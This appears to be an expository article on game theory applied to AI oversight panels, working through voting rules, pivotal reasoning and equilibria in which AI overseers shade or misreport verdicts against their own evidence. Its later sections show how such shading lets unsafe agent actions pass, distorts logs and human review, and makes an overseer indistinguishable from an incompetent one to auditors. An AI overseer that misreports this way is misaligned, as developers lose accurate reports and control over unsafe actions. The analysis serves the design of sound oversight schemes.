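# When AI systems in voting or ensemble oversight schemes have incentives to misreport

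## AI panels as juries: the model and its terms

An AI oversight panel is a group of AI models that each judge the same action or answer, with a rule that combines their verdicts into one decision. Developers build panels because a single model often judges wrongly, and they expect the mistakes of several models to cancel out. The mathematics behind that expectation comes from the study of juries and assumes that each member votes according to its own evidence. In the 1990s, game theorists showed that a juror can have good reason to vote against their own evidence, even when every juror wants the right verdict. An AI model that aims for the right panel decision could face the same incentive.

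In a simple example, eleven AI models check the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little human direction. The agent proposes to delete a set of old database files. Each of the eleven models reads the record of the agent's work and either flags the deletion as unsafe or clears it as safe. Six or more flags block the deletion; otherwise it goes ahead. Each model is an *overseer*, its verdict is its *report*, and the eleven together are the *panel*.

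Panels in recent research tend to be smaller, and their members are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky describe such "juries" as a practical and quickly adopted alternative to a single judge. Some juries grade model outputs. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which is about repairing the safety behaviour of modified models, three language models from different developers labelled each open-ended answer, and the majority label was used. *CourtGuard* (2026), a content safety paper, includes a comparison system in which three copies of one model rate a response separately and a formula for merging uncertain evidence combines their ratings.

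Other panels check agents. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), three small models from three families read transcripts of coding agents and decided by majority vote whether an attack had succeeded. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used five models to judge the safety of agents' actions. Individually, the models matched the reference labels on 63.0% to 74.1% of items, and no model was best on every kind of question. The examples below assume an overseer that is right 70% of the time, which is realistic given these results.

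### The jury model

*Commitee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) sets out the standard jury model in full. Each part of the model has a counterpart in oversight.

| Jury | Oversight panel |
|---|---|
| Defendant guilty or innocent (the two *states*) | Action unsafe or safe |
| Prior probability of guilt | Probability that the action is unsafe before any overseer adds its own evidence |
| A juror's private evidence | The overseer's *signal*: a danger sign or a safe sign |
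| Vote to convict or acquit | Report that flags or clears |
| Votes needed to convict | *Quota*: the number of flags that blocks the action |
| Acquitting the guilty | A miss: an unsafe action goes ahead |
| Convicting the innocent | A false alarm: the panel blocks a safe action |
| Threshold of reasonable doubt | *Decision threshold*: the probability of danger above which blocking is better |

Signals can be wrong: in the running example, each overseer sees a danger sign 70% of the time when an action is unsafe, and a safe sign 70% of the time when it is safe. The model allows these two accuracies to differ, for example when an overseer recognises harmless actions more reliably than harmful ones. Once the state is fixed, the overseers' signals are independent of one another.

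The prior in Laslier and Weibull's model includes whatever all members have seen, so a member's private signal is only the information it has beyond that. A record that every overseer reads is therefore part of the prior. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1999) gives the example of jurors with different areas of expertise, each able to evaluate some of the evidence better than the others can. AI models with different training, tools or portions of the record would differ in a similar way. Eleven identical copies that read the same text and draw the same inference from it have one signal between them in the jury model.

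The decision threshold follows from the losses. Write $L_M$ for the loss from a miss and $L_F$ for the loss from a false alarm. A decider who puts the probability of danger at $x$ expects to lose $xL_M$ by clearing the action and $(1-x)L_F$ by blocking it. Blocking is better when

$$x > \frac{L_F}{L_F+L_M}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Overseers have a *common interest* when they all value every outcome the same way, so they share a threshold. Laslier and Weibull assume only that committee members agree on the right decision in each state. Members may still weigh the two errors differently and start from different priors.

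An overseer updates its prior on its signal before comparing its belief with the threshold. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is in one state as in the other. If one action in ten is unsafe, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9. A danger sign is 70/30 times as probable from an unsafe action as from a safe one, so it raises the odds to 7 to 27, a probability of about 21%. That is above a 10% threshold and below a 50% one, so two overseers with the same evidence and beliefs can give opposite verdicts if they weigh the errors differently, and neither is misreporting.

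A language model's suspicion probably comes in degrees. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) covers this case by letting signals vary continuously, with higher signals pointing more strongly to guilt. A juror who decides alone compares the signal's likelihood ratio with the relative harm of convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts when the signal is above a cutoff and acquits when it is below. Similarly, an AI overseer would form a suspicion score and flag every action whose score exceeds a fixed value.

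### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that each of $n$ voters is right with the same probability $p$, that $p$ is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The probability that a majority is right then rises as the group grows through odd sizes, and it approaches certainty. For odd $n$ it equals

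$$P_{\text{maj}}=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. For eleven overseers who are each right 70% of the time, the terms from six to eleven add up to 0.922, so the panel is right about 92% of the time. Three such overseers would reach 78% and twenty-one would reach 97%. When members are each right less than half the time, the panel is less accurate than a single member. Eleven overseers who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only about 25% of the time.

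Even a panel whose majority is reliable is seldom unanimous. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, derive the probability that each side of a vote has at least two members. By their formula, the panel of eleven splits this way in about 89% of cases, and all eleven are right together in only 2%. A verdict's reliability also depends on its margin. If both states are equally likely beforehand, each flag multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3 and each clearance divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. A six-to-five verdict is therefore only as reliable as a single overseer, at 70%. Sasahara and colleagues give a similar case with fourteen advisers, where a majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time after an eight-to-six split.

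In the example panel, a quota of six flags blocks 92% of unsafe actions and 7.8% of safe ones. A quota of nine reduces false alarms to about 0.06% of safe actions but blocks only 31% of unsafe ones, while a quota of four blocks 99.6% of unsafe actions and 43% of safe ones. The choice of quota matters less in very large panels. About 70% of overseers flag an unsafe action and about 30% flag a safe one, so by the condition that Feddersen and Pesendorfer state, any quota between 30% and 70% of the members would give the right decision almost every time.

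All these figures depend on the theorem's assumptions, and critics attack independence most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot does not make votes independent. Voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and methods, and these common causes make their errors coincide. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) illustrates the effect outside oversight, in classifying speakers at city council meetings. Three classifiers built on the same underlying model were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best classifier alone. For panels of language-model judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single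 judge outperformed the panel because the judges' errors were correlated.

An overseer can be competent on average but not on every kind of case. One that is right on 70% of all cases may be right on nearly all the easy ones and wrong on most of the misleading ones, such as cases in which an agent has left a false but convincing explanation in the record. On the misleading cases, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for this, in which the majority's accuracy still rises with panel size but levels off below certainty. *AURA-Eval* provides a hint of the problem. On the 140 items where its five judges disagreed but still produced a majority, the best judge matched the reference label 60.7% of the time and the worst 44.3%. Some drop in accuracy on these items is unavoidable, since at least one judge must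 be wrong whenever judges disagree.

*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) also relaxes the requirement that everyone vote. In its model, agents learn from feedback how reliable they are and vote only when their confidence passes a set level. Karge proves that a guarantee like Condorcet's still holds for the agents that remain, and suggests using the scheme to reduce confident falsehoods from groups of language models.

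Condorcet's formula also relies on an assumption that long went unstated, that each member's vote matches its signal. An overseer that sees a sign of danger flags, and one that sees a sign of safety clears. Independence and competence are properties of the evidence, but this assumption concerns how members turn their evidence into votes. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked whether rational members would vote this way.

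### Sincere, informative and strategic reports

An overseer's report can be honest in two senses. A *sincere* report is the one the overseer would make if it alone decided the case, given its own signal. An *informative* report follows the signal, flagging the action on a danger sign and clearing it otherwise. When safe and unsafe actions are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, the sincere report is also the informative one, because a danger sign puts the probability of danger at 70% and a safe sign puts it at 30%, on either side of the 50% threshold.

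Sincere reports can be uninformative when unsafe actions are very rare. Suppose that one action in a thousand is unsafe and that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so an overseer should clear any action with less than a 10% chance of being unsafe. A danger sign raises the odds that an action is unsafe from 1:999 to 7:2,997, which is a probability of about 0.23%. An overseer deciding alone should therefore clear every action, whichever sign it sees. Its reports are all sincere, but the panel learns nothing about the case from them.

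Laslier and Weibull give the exact boundary. Let $\mu$ be the prior probability that the action is unsafe, and let

$$\gamma=\frac{\mu L_M}{(1-\mu)L_F},$$

which compares the expected losses from the two errors before any signal arrives. With signals that are right with probability $q$ in both states, following the signal is the best policy for a lone decider only if $\gamma$ lies between $(1-q)/q$ and $q/(1-q)$. At 70% accuracy the range runs from 3/7 to 7/3. When one action in a thousand is unsafe, a miss would have to be about 430 times as bad as a false alarm before a single danger sign justified a flag. Extreme rarity is not essential, though. In an example of Laslier and Weibull's, guilt and innocence are equally likely and a false conviction is twice as bad as a false acquittal. A juror whose signal is only 60% accurate should then vote to acquit whatever the signal shows.

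Sincere reporting can therefore waste evidence that the panel as a whole could use. If nine of the eleven overseers in the rare-danger case receive danger signs and two receive safe signs, these signals multiply the odds of danger by $(7/3)^7$, or roughly 377, and raise its probability from 0.1% to 27%. That is well above the 10% threshold, so someone who saw all eleven signals would block the action, but all eleven sincere overseers would vote to clear it. Informative reports would preserve the evidence, but a simple majority would be a bad way to use it, because the panel would block about 78 safe actions in every thousand to catch most of the unsafe ones.

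A *strategic* report is the one that best serves an overseer's aim, given how the other members report. Because each member's best report depends on the others', a theory of strategic reporting has to find sets of behaviour in which every member is doing the best they can given the rest. The usual tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Two drivers who meet on a road and both keep right are in equilibrium, since either would crash by switching sides alone. An equilibrium can still have bad results. Duggan and Martinelli note that a jury needing more than one vote to convict is in equilibrium if every juror always acquits, whatever the evidence. The same holds for eleven overseers who always clear when six flags are needed to block, because no single overseer can change the outcome by starting to flag.

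Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting by every member is in general not a Nash equilibrium, even when members share a common interest. This is because a vote matters only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the panel's decision given the other votes, and the circumstances that make it pivotal are themselves evidence about the case. Under some quotas and priors, however, the sincere report is also the strategic one.

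### Misreporting, error, bias and conformity

An overseer *misreports*, or *shades*, when it reports something other than its sincere judgement, either always or with some probability. For example, an overseer is shading its reports if it would block a deletion when deciding alone but clears such deletions one time in five as a panel member. The term does not imply that the consequences are good or bad. In the rare-danger case, an overseer that flagged whenever it saw a danger sign would be misreporting, because it would clear the action if it decided alone, but it would also be passing on evidence that sincere reports leave out.

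Honest error is different from misreporting and much more common. Each overseer in the running example always reports its own judgement and is still wrong 30% of the time, and the frequent split votes that Sasahara and colleagues calculate come from these errors alone. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence of misreporting. The three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* all gave the same label on only about 22% of some 280,000 answers. If the label had two values, three coin tosses would match more often, 25% of the time. Differences in the judges' ability, or in how they applied the grading instructions, could produce that figure of 22% without any shading.

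Shared bias, by contrast, makes overseers agree when they are wrong. If several models learned from similar data that a certain kind of file deletion is routine, all of them may approve a harmful deletion, even though each model reports its actual judgement. The votes alone don't show whether a unanimous panel is right. Changing the members' incentives would not fix this, but using different models or giving them better evidence might.

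Conformity is harder to classify as sincere reporting or misreporting. An overseer that sees the other reports before giving its own may treat them as evidence and change its mind. Its report is then sincere but adds little new information. It may also keep its original judgement and repeat the majority's verdict, which is misreporting even if the overseer has not considered how its report will affect the panel's decision. In both cases, the panel loses independence. In a classical model from the jury literature, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. In a panel where the leader and the other overseers are each right 70% of the time on their own, a follower votes correctly when the leader is wrong only if it does not copy and also judges correctly. If followers copy more than two times in seven, most of them are wrong whenever the leader is, and a very large panel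 is no more accurate than the leader alone.

The definition of sincerity suggests a way to tell these cases apart. An experimenter can give an overseer the same evidence in two settings, once with sole power over the decision and once as a panel member who cannot see the other reports, and repeat the comparison often enough to average out the randomness in a model's answers. Honest error and shared bias affect both settings equally. Conformity should not appear in either, because the overseer never sees the other reports. A persistent gap between the two settings points to shading, provided the instructions differ only in who decides.

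In their statistical work on panels, Acharya and colleagues treat several failures of judging models, including flattery of the user and refusals to answer, as faults of unknown cause. They design a way of combining scores that tolerates such faults in up to half of the members. This protects a panel against a few bad judges, but an incentive for members to shade their reports can affect all of them at once, so even a panel of capable and well-meaning overseers could exceed the limit.

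## Why a well-meaning overseer may report against its own evidence

Overseers with a common interest can still have a reason to misreport, because a single report affects the outcome only in an unusual subset of cases. Austen-Smith and Banks's argument has three premises.

### The pivotal argument

The argument starts from the premise that each overseer wants the panel to decide correctly and attaches no value to its own report as such.

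In a panel of $n$ overseers that blocks an action when at least $k$ of them flag it, one overseer's report changes the decision only if exactly $k-1$ of the others flag. If fewer do, the action goes ahead whatever this overseer reports, and if more do, the panel blocks it anyway. Since the overseer's report matters only when it is pivotal in this way, the overseer can choose its report as though it knew it was pivotal.

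Being pivotal is also evidence, because if the other overseers report their signals truthfully, $k-1$ of them saw danger signs and the remaining $n-k$ saw safe signs. In all but the smallest panels, those signals together provide much more evidence than the overseer's own.

A rational overseer therefore assumes that its report will decide the outcome, infers what the other overseers' signals must be for that to be true, and bases its report on those signals and its own. Sometimes its own signal puts the probability of danger above the decision threshold, but the combined evidence puts it below. The overseer should then clear an action that it believes is unsafe.

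None of this requires the overseer to see the other reports. Its report affects the outcome only if the others are one flag short of the quota, so it should choose what to report on the supposition that they are, however unlikely that seems. Similarly, someone drafting a contract clause that takes effect only if sales fall should write it on the supposition that sales have fallen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury of nine that decides by majority. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty supposes that the other eight are split four to four, infers that four competent colleagues believe in innocence, and votes to acquit. But four colleagues also believe in guilt, and if jurors are equally accurate about guilty and innocent defendants, the eight opinions cancel out, leaving the juror with only their own evidence. A split changes the juror's mind only if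 it is more likely in one state than in the other. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) lists the asymmetries that can undermine informative voting: in the prior, in the members' accuracy, in the costs of the two errors, or in how the voting rule treats the two verdicts. If none of these is present, informative voting is always an equilibrium. The panel of eleven in the running example, with equal priors and equally bad errors, therefore gives its members no reason to vote against their own evidence.

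### Three overseers and a majority vote

Oversight is seldom so symmetrical, because an overseer tuned to catch most unsafe actions will usually raise many false alarms. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) uses signals of this kind in an example about pandemic policy. Its figures also suit a panel of three overseers, where each sees a danger sign in 90% of unsafe actions and 40% of safe ones. Half of all actions are unsafe, blocking a safe action is as bad as allowing an unsafe one, and two flags block an action.

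An overseer that decides alone should follow its signal, so its sincere report is also informative. A danger sign appears for 90% of unsafe actions and 40% of safe ones. If the two kinds of action are equally likely beforehand, a danger sign raises the probability that the action is unsafe to 69%, and a safe sign lowers it to 14%.

Now suppose that the second and third overseers report informatively, and consider the first. Its report matters only if the other two disagree. They disagree about an unsafe action with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$ and about a safe one with probability $2\times0.4\times0.6=0.48$. A disagreement is thus a sign of safety in its own right, and by itself it lowers the probability of danger to 27%. If the first overseer has also seen a danger sign, the probability is

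$$\frac{0.18\times0.9}{0.18\times0.9+0.48\times0.4}=\frac{0.162}{0.354}\approx 0.46.$$

That is below the 50% threshold, so the overseer should clear the action. With a safe sign the probability is 6%, so its best policy is to clear the action whichever sign it sees.

The result follows from the unequal strength of the two signs. These overseers flag danger readily, so a danger sign raises the odds of danger only 2.25-fold, while a safe sign cuts them to a sixth. When the other two overseers disagree, the safe sign outweighs the danger sign, and it still slightly outweighs both danger signs if the third overseer sees one too.

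| Arrangement | Share of unsafe actions it blocks | Share of safe actions it blocks | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Majority, all three informative | 97.2% | 35.2% | 81% |
| Majority, one overseer always clears | 81% | 16% | 82.5% |
| Quota of three, all informative | 72.9% | 6.4% | 83.25% |

When one overseer always clears actions, the panel blocks an action only if both of the others flag it. The panel then misses more unsafe actions, but it avoids enough false alarms to perform 1.5 percentage points better overall.

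The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters may care about being sincere as well as about the outcome, and that in a large group even a slight concern for sincerity prevails, because a single vote is so unlikely to be pivotal. In the panel of three, suppressing a danger sign improves the chance of a right decision by only about 2.3 percentage points, so an overseer would report honestly if it valued an honest report at more than 2.3% of the value of a right decision. But as panels get larger, the incentive to misreport can grow before it shrinks. In a panel of eleven with the same signals and a simple majority, an overseer that sees a danger sign while the other ten are evenly split should put the probability of danger at 1.6%. If it always cleared, the panel's accuracy would rise from 87.7% to 91.6%. The panels that developers use are too small to assume that a slight concern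 for sincerity will outweigh this incentive.

### When informative reporting is an equilibrium

If one overseer always clears and the other two follow their own evidence, the panel is in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no overseer can do better by changing its strategy alone. The calculation above shows this for the first overseer, the one that always clears. Because the first never flags, the second overseer's report changes the outcome only when the third flags. In that case the third has seen a danger sign, which puts the odds of danger at 9 to 4. If the second also sees a danger sign, the odds rise to 81 to 16, or 84%, and it should flag. If it sees a safe sign, they fall to 9 to 24, or 27%, and it should clear. The same reasoning applies to the third. The first overseer therefore always disregards its own evidence, even though all three share the same aim.

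Under a quota of three, it is an equilibrium for every overseer to report its own signal truthfully. An overseer's report then changes the outcome only when both of the others flag, and in that case the odds are 81 to 16 in favor of danger before it considers its own signal. A danger signal raises the probability of danger to 92%, so the overseer should flag, while a safe signal lowers it to 46%, so it should clear.

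The 46% figure appears under both rules because it describes the same evidence, two danger signs and one safe sign. A person who saw all three signals would clear the action in that case and block it only when all three were danger signs. Of the two rules, only the quota of three carries out this policy.

The point holds generally for overseers of equal accuracy. If everyone reports informatively, a pivotal overseer can work out the panel's entire evidence: there are $k$ danger signs if its own signal is one, and $k-1$ otherwise. With a decision threshold $t$, following the signal is best for it exactly when

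$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid k-1\text{ danger signs})\;\le\; t\;\le\; P(\text{unsafe}\mid k\text{ danger signs}).$$

The same inequality makes $k$ the best quota for overseers who report informatively, because the panel should block on $k$ danger signs and clear on one fewer. Informative reporting is therefore an equilibrium if and only if the quota is optimal for the evidence. This is Austen-Smith and Banks's result, as stated in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002). Only part of it holds when members differ in accuracy. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also give a short proof that informative voting is rational under any optimal rule. If one member could improve the outcome by, say, reversing its vote on certain signals, the designer could have written that reversal into the rule, so the rule would not have been optimal.

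The result also covers the rare-danger case, in which eleven sincere overseers clear everything. The best quota is nine flags, because nine danger signs put the probability of danger at 27%, above the 10% threshold, while eight put it at 6.5%. Under that quota, it is an equilibrium for every overseer to flag whenever it sees a danger sign, even though every such flag is a misreport here.

A developer can choose a good quota without knowing exactly how common unsafe actions are. In the panel of three, a quota of three is best when between 8% and 54% of actions are unsafe. With eleven overseers of the same kind, a quota of eight is best when between 25% and 82% are unsafe. But a poor choice reduces accuracy more in the larger panel. When half of all actions are unsafe and all eleven overseers report informatively, the panel is right 97.6% of the time with a quota of eight and 87.7% with a simple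 majority.

Strategic reporting can recover much of that loss, but not all of it. If three of the eleven overseers always clear and the other eight follow their signals, the majority rule reaches 95.6%, which is also an equilibrium. Costinot and Kartik (2005), in *On Optimal Voting Rules with Homogeneous Preferences*, prove that only one voting rule lets a group decide every case as it would if all signals were public, and only if every member votes informatively. Their proof assumes that each member's signal would matter in some circumstances. In the panel of three, no combination of policies under majority rule exceeds 82.5%.

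### McLennan's reply

Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that there was not yet a satisfactory foundation in rational choice for the claim that majorities do better than individuals. In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) answered that common interest provides that foundation.

An overseer's policy consists of two probabilities, the chance that it flags on a danger sign and the chance that it flags on a safe sign. Let $U(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ be the expected value of the panel's decision when the overseers use policies $s_1$ to $s_n$. Because the overseers have a common interest and a common prior, they all want to maximize $U$. $U$ varies continuously with the policies, so some combination $s^*$ maximizes it. If one overseer could do better than $s^*$ by changing only its own policy, the change would raise $U$ above its maximum, which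 is impossible. So $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

Sincere reporting by everyone is one of the combinations over which $U$ was maximised, so the best equilibrium is at least as good as sincere reporting. If a sincere panel is more accurate than its best member, so is a strategic panel in some equilibrium. If a sincere panel's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows, the error rate also falls to zero along some sequence of equilibria. In the panel of three, the best equilibrium under majority rule is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 81% for sincere reporting. Strategic reporting by well-meaning overseers can therefore compensate for a poorly chosen rule, and Condorcet's case for panels does not require overseers to report sincerely.

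The idea is older than the jury literature. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 work on team theory, the branch of economics that studies organisations whose members share a goal but hold different information. In 1962 Radner had proved a stronger result for teams whose costs are smooth and strictly convex in their members' decisions. In such a team, a set of policies that no single member can improve is also the best set for the whole team. Voting panels fall outside this class because each report must be either a flag or a clearance, so a panel can be stuck in an equilibrium that is far from its best.

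### Identical copies of one model

In the 82.5% equilibrium, one overseer always clears and the other two follow their signals. Three copies of one model with identical instructions have no obvious way to divide these roles, since any reasoning that leads one copy to always clear would lead the others to do the same. The copies may still receive different signals, for instance if each reads a different part of an agent's record.

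McLennan's theorem has a version for this situation. In a symmetric environment, where exchanging two members makes no difference, the best policy that all members can share is also an equilibrium. This is less obvious than the main theorem, because the best combination of policies may not be a shared one. Emmons and colleagues show that a copy still cannot gain by switching alone. Suppose that one copy could gain $g$ by switching from the shared policy to some other policy. Let every copy make that switch with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that exactly one of $n$ copies switches is about $n\varepsilon$, which contributes an expected gain of about $n\varepsilon g$. The chance that two or more switch is of the order of $\varepsilon^2$, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, any expected harm from simultaneous switches is far smaller than this gain. The new shared policy would then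 beat the old one, which contradicts the assumption that the old one was the best. Emmons and colleagues extend the result to shared policies that are best only among similar ones, the kind that gradual training tends to find.

In the panel of three, the best shared policy is to clear on every safe sign and to flag on a danger sign with a probability $r$ that satisfies

$$0.9\times 0.9r(1-0.9r)=0.4\times 0.4r(1-0.4r).$$

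The solution is $r\approx0.977$. Each of the three copies suppresses only about one danger sign in 44, and the panel's accuracy barely rises, from 81% to 81.05%. With eleven copies, however, the best shared policy under a simple majority suppresses about one danger sign in six and raises accuracy from 87.7% to 92.2%.

Emmons and colleagues warn that optima of this mixed kind, in which agents randomise, can be unstable. No single copy can improve on them, but two or more often can by changing together in different ways. In random games they generated with shared payoffs and two to five players, the best shared policy they found was unstable in this sense 36% to 60% of the time. The panel of three is unstable in the same way. If one copy begins to clear slightly more often, the other two do best to flag on every danger sign, and the first then does best to always clear. Including a seat number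 in each copy's instructions might be enough to start this process.

### What a shared aim does not guarantee

McLennan's theorem concerns the best equilibrium, and a panel may settle in a much worse one. Three overseers who always vote to clear are in equilibrium under majority rule, just as eleven are, and their panel is right only half the time. Laslier and Weibull show that many such uninformative equilibria remain even with a straw vote, a trial ballot before the binding one. For large groups, Han and colleagues find that an equilibrium almost certainly reaches the decision an informed majority would want if it withstands changes of policy by several members together as well as by one. This helps only if overseers can change policy together, and a developer may have good reasons to prevent that.

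Overseers also need to coordinate to reach a good equilibrium. One overseer that always clears helps the panel of three, but if two do so, the panel can never block anything and its accuracy drops to 50%. The pivotal argument gives each of the three the same reason to be the one that clears. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's 2002 paper identifies the central difficulty as the fact that a departure from informative voting may be an improvement only if a single member makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reasoning undermines itself when everyone adopts it, since it assumes that the others are sincere. This removes the reason for clearing but doesn't give any single overseer a reason to resume flagging.

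An overseer can also be wrong about its colleagues. Suppose the first overseer always clears actions because it believes the other two raise false alarms on 40% of safe ones. In fact they are right 70% of the time whether an action is safe or unsafe, so a disagreement between them is not evidence either way. Because the first overseer ignores its own signal, the panel is right 70% of the time instead of 80.5%. Predicting colleagues may be hard even for a capable model. According to *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025), earlier research on this kind of voting does not guarantee that a simple equilibrium exists.

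Overseers that share a goal with one another may not share it with the developer. Suppose the developer considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it wants to block any action with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Two danger signs and one safe sign put that chance at 46%, and one danger sign and two safe ones put it at 6%. The developer therefore wants to block on two danger signs, and the best rule it could choose is a majority vote in which each overseer reports the sign it saw. But if the overseers treat the two errors as equally bad, they do better by their own standard when one of them always votes to clear the action. The share of unsafe actions that the panel lets through then rises from 2.8% to 19%. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, the developer's expected loss per action triples, from 0.30 to 0.94. A developer that monitored only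 overall accuracy would see an improvement, from 81% to 82.5%.

Shading can also mislead people who use the reports for other purposes. One flag and two clearances indicate a 6% chance of danger if all three overseers report informatively, but 27% if one always clears. An engineer who reads the log without knowing about the shading will therefore underestimate the danger more than fourfold. Many developers would want a person to review any case on which the panel disagrees. An unsafe action escapes that review if it receives three clearances, which happens to one unsafe action in 1,000 under informative reporting and one in 100 when one overseer always clears. Shading distorts the overseer's own record most, because the overseer sees a danger sign in 90% of unsafe actions and flags none of them. An auditor who checked its reports against the truth could not tell it from a model that cannot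 recognise danger or one that wants unsafe actions to go ahead.

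## Rules that need every overseer to agree

A developer who fears misses more than false alarms may let an action through only if every overseer approves it. If each of twelve overseers independently sees a safe sign in 30% of unsafe actions and reports what it sees, all twelve approve an unsafe action with probability $0.3^{12}$, or about once in 1.9 million cases. Juries that must be unanimous to convict rest on the same idea, since one doubtful juror is enough to protect an innocent defendant.

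In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that this protection can fail when jurors vote strategically. Applying their result here means reversing the earlier comparison between juries and panels. A unanimous jury needs every vote to convict, and this panel needs every vote to approve, so convicting corresponds to approving and an innocent defendant to an unsafe action. Convicting the innocent, the error that unanimity is supposed to prevent, corresponds to a miss.

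### Why an overseer approves despite a danger sign

When every overseer must approve an action, one overseer's report changes the outcome only if all the others approve, because any other flag blocks the action anyway. Suppose that safe and unsafe actions are equally common and that the other eleven overseers report what they see. If the twelfth sees a danger sign, it should reason as though the other eleven had seen safe signs. The danger sign cancels one safe sign, and the remaining ten put the odds at $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of safety, so the twelfth overseer should approve. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen describes voting against one's own evidence in this way as a means for a juror with limited information to delegate the decision to the group.

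As under majority rule, this reasoning fails if every overseer follows it. If the other eleven approve whatever they see, an overseer with a danger sign still puts the probability of danger at 70% and should flag. Neither informative reporting nor automatic approval is therefore an equilibrium. In the equilibrium where all twelve use the same policy, each overseer always approves on a safe sign and approves on a danger sign with some probability $\sigma$ between 0 and 1.

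To find $\sigma$, let $q$ be the probability that a signal is right. An overseer then approves a safe action with probability $a_S=q+(1-q)\sigma$ and an unsafe one with probability $a_U=(1-q)+q\sigma$. An overseer that sees a danger sign will randomise only if approving and flagging have the same expected loss, given that the other $n-1$ overseers all approve. This requires

$$\gamma\,q\,a_U^{\,n-1}=(1-q)\,a_S^{\,n-1},$$

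where $\gamma$ is, as before, the expected loss from misses divided by the expected loss from false alarms before any signal arrives. The left side is proportional to the loss from approving an unsafe action, and the right side to the loss from blocking a safe one. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma=\frac{\beta q-(1-q)}{q-\beta(1-q)},\qquad \beta=\left(\frac{1-q}{\gamma q}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

The formula holds when $\gamma$ lies between $(1-q)/q$ and $(q/(1-q))^{n-2}$. Below that range, overseers approve everything. Above it, they no longer approve when they see signs of danger.

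The overseers don't have to randomize their votes. Duggan and Martinelli replace the two signals in the model with a continuous range. Jurors in their version convict on some signals of innocence and acquit on others that are equally strong. Any irrelevant detail can determine which signals lead to which vote, as long as it divides them in the right proportion. For an AI overseer, the wording of a log entry could be such a detail.

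As under majority rule, the overseers can also settle into an equilibrium that ignores the evidence. In this case, nobody ever approves. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026) finds both kinds of equilibrium in a two-player version of the game, where a reform passes only if both players vote for it.

### Twelve overseers with 70% accuracy

With $n=12$, $q=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$ (both states are equally common and both errors equally bad), $\beta$ is 0.926 and $\sigma$ is 0.824. An overseer that sees a danger sign therefore approves the action about 82% of the time. Overall, each overseer approves 87.7% of unsafe actions and 94.7% of safe ones. Raising these rates to the twelfth power gives the panel's approval rates, which the table compares with those of other arrangements.

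| Arrangement | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions that the panel blocks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All twelve must approve, informative reports | 0.00005% | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| All twelve must approve, shared equilibrium | 20.7% | 47.8% | 34.2% |
| Ten must approve, shared equilibrium | 13.0% | 28.4% | 20.7% |
| Seven must approve, informative reports (an equilibrium) | 3.9% | 11.8% | 7.8% |

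Shading improves the panel's decisions by the overseers' own standard. An informative panel blocks nearly every safe action because twelve overseers rarely all see safe signs. Its average error is 49.3%, barely below the 50% it would get by blocking everything. Strategic reports cut the average error to 34.2%, but the panel then lets through about one unsafe action in five, even though the developer chose the rule to make such misses almost impossible.

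The rule also changes how strongly an approval indicates that an action is safe. Under informative reporting, an action that all twelve overseers approve has about one chance in 26,000 of being unsafe. In the shared equilibrium the chance is 28%, only slightly lower than the 30% chance after approval by one overseer working alone.

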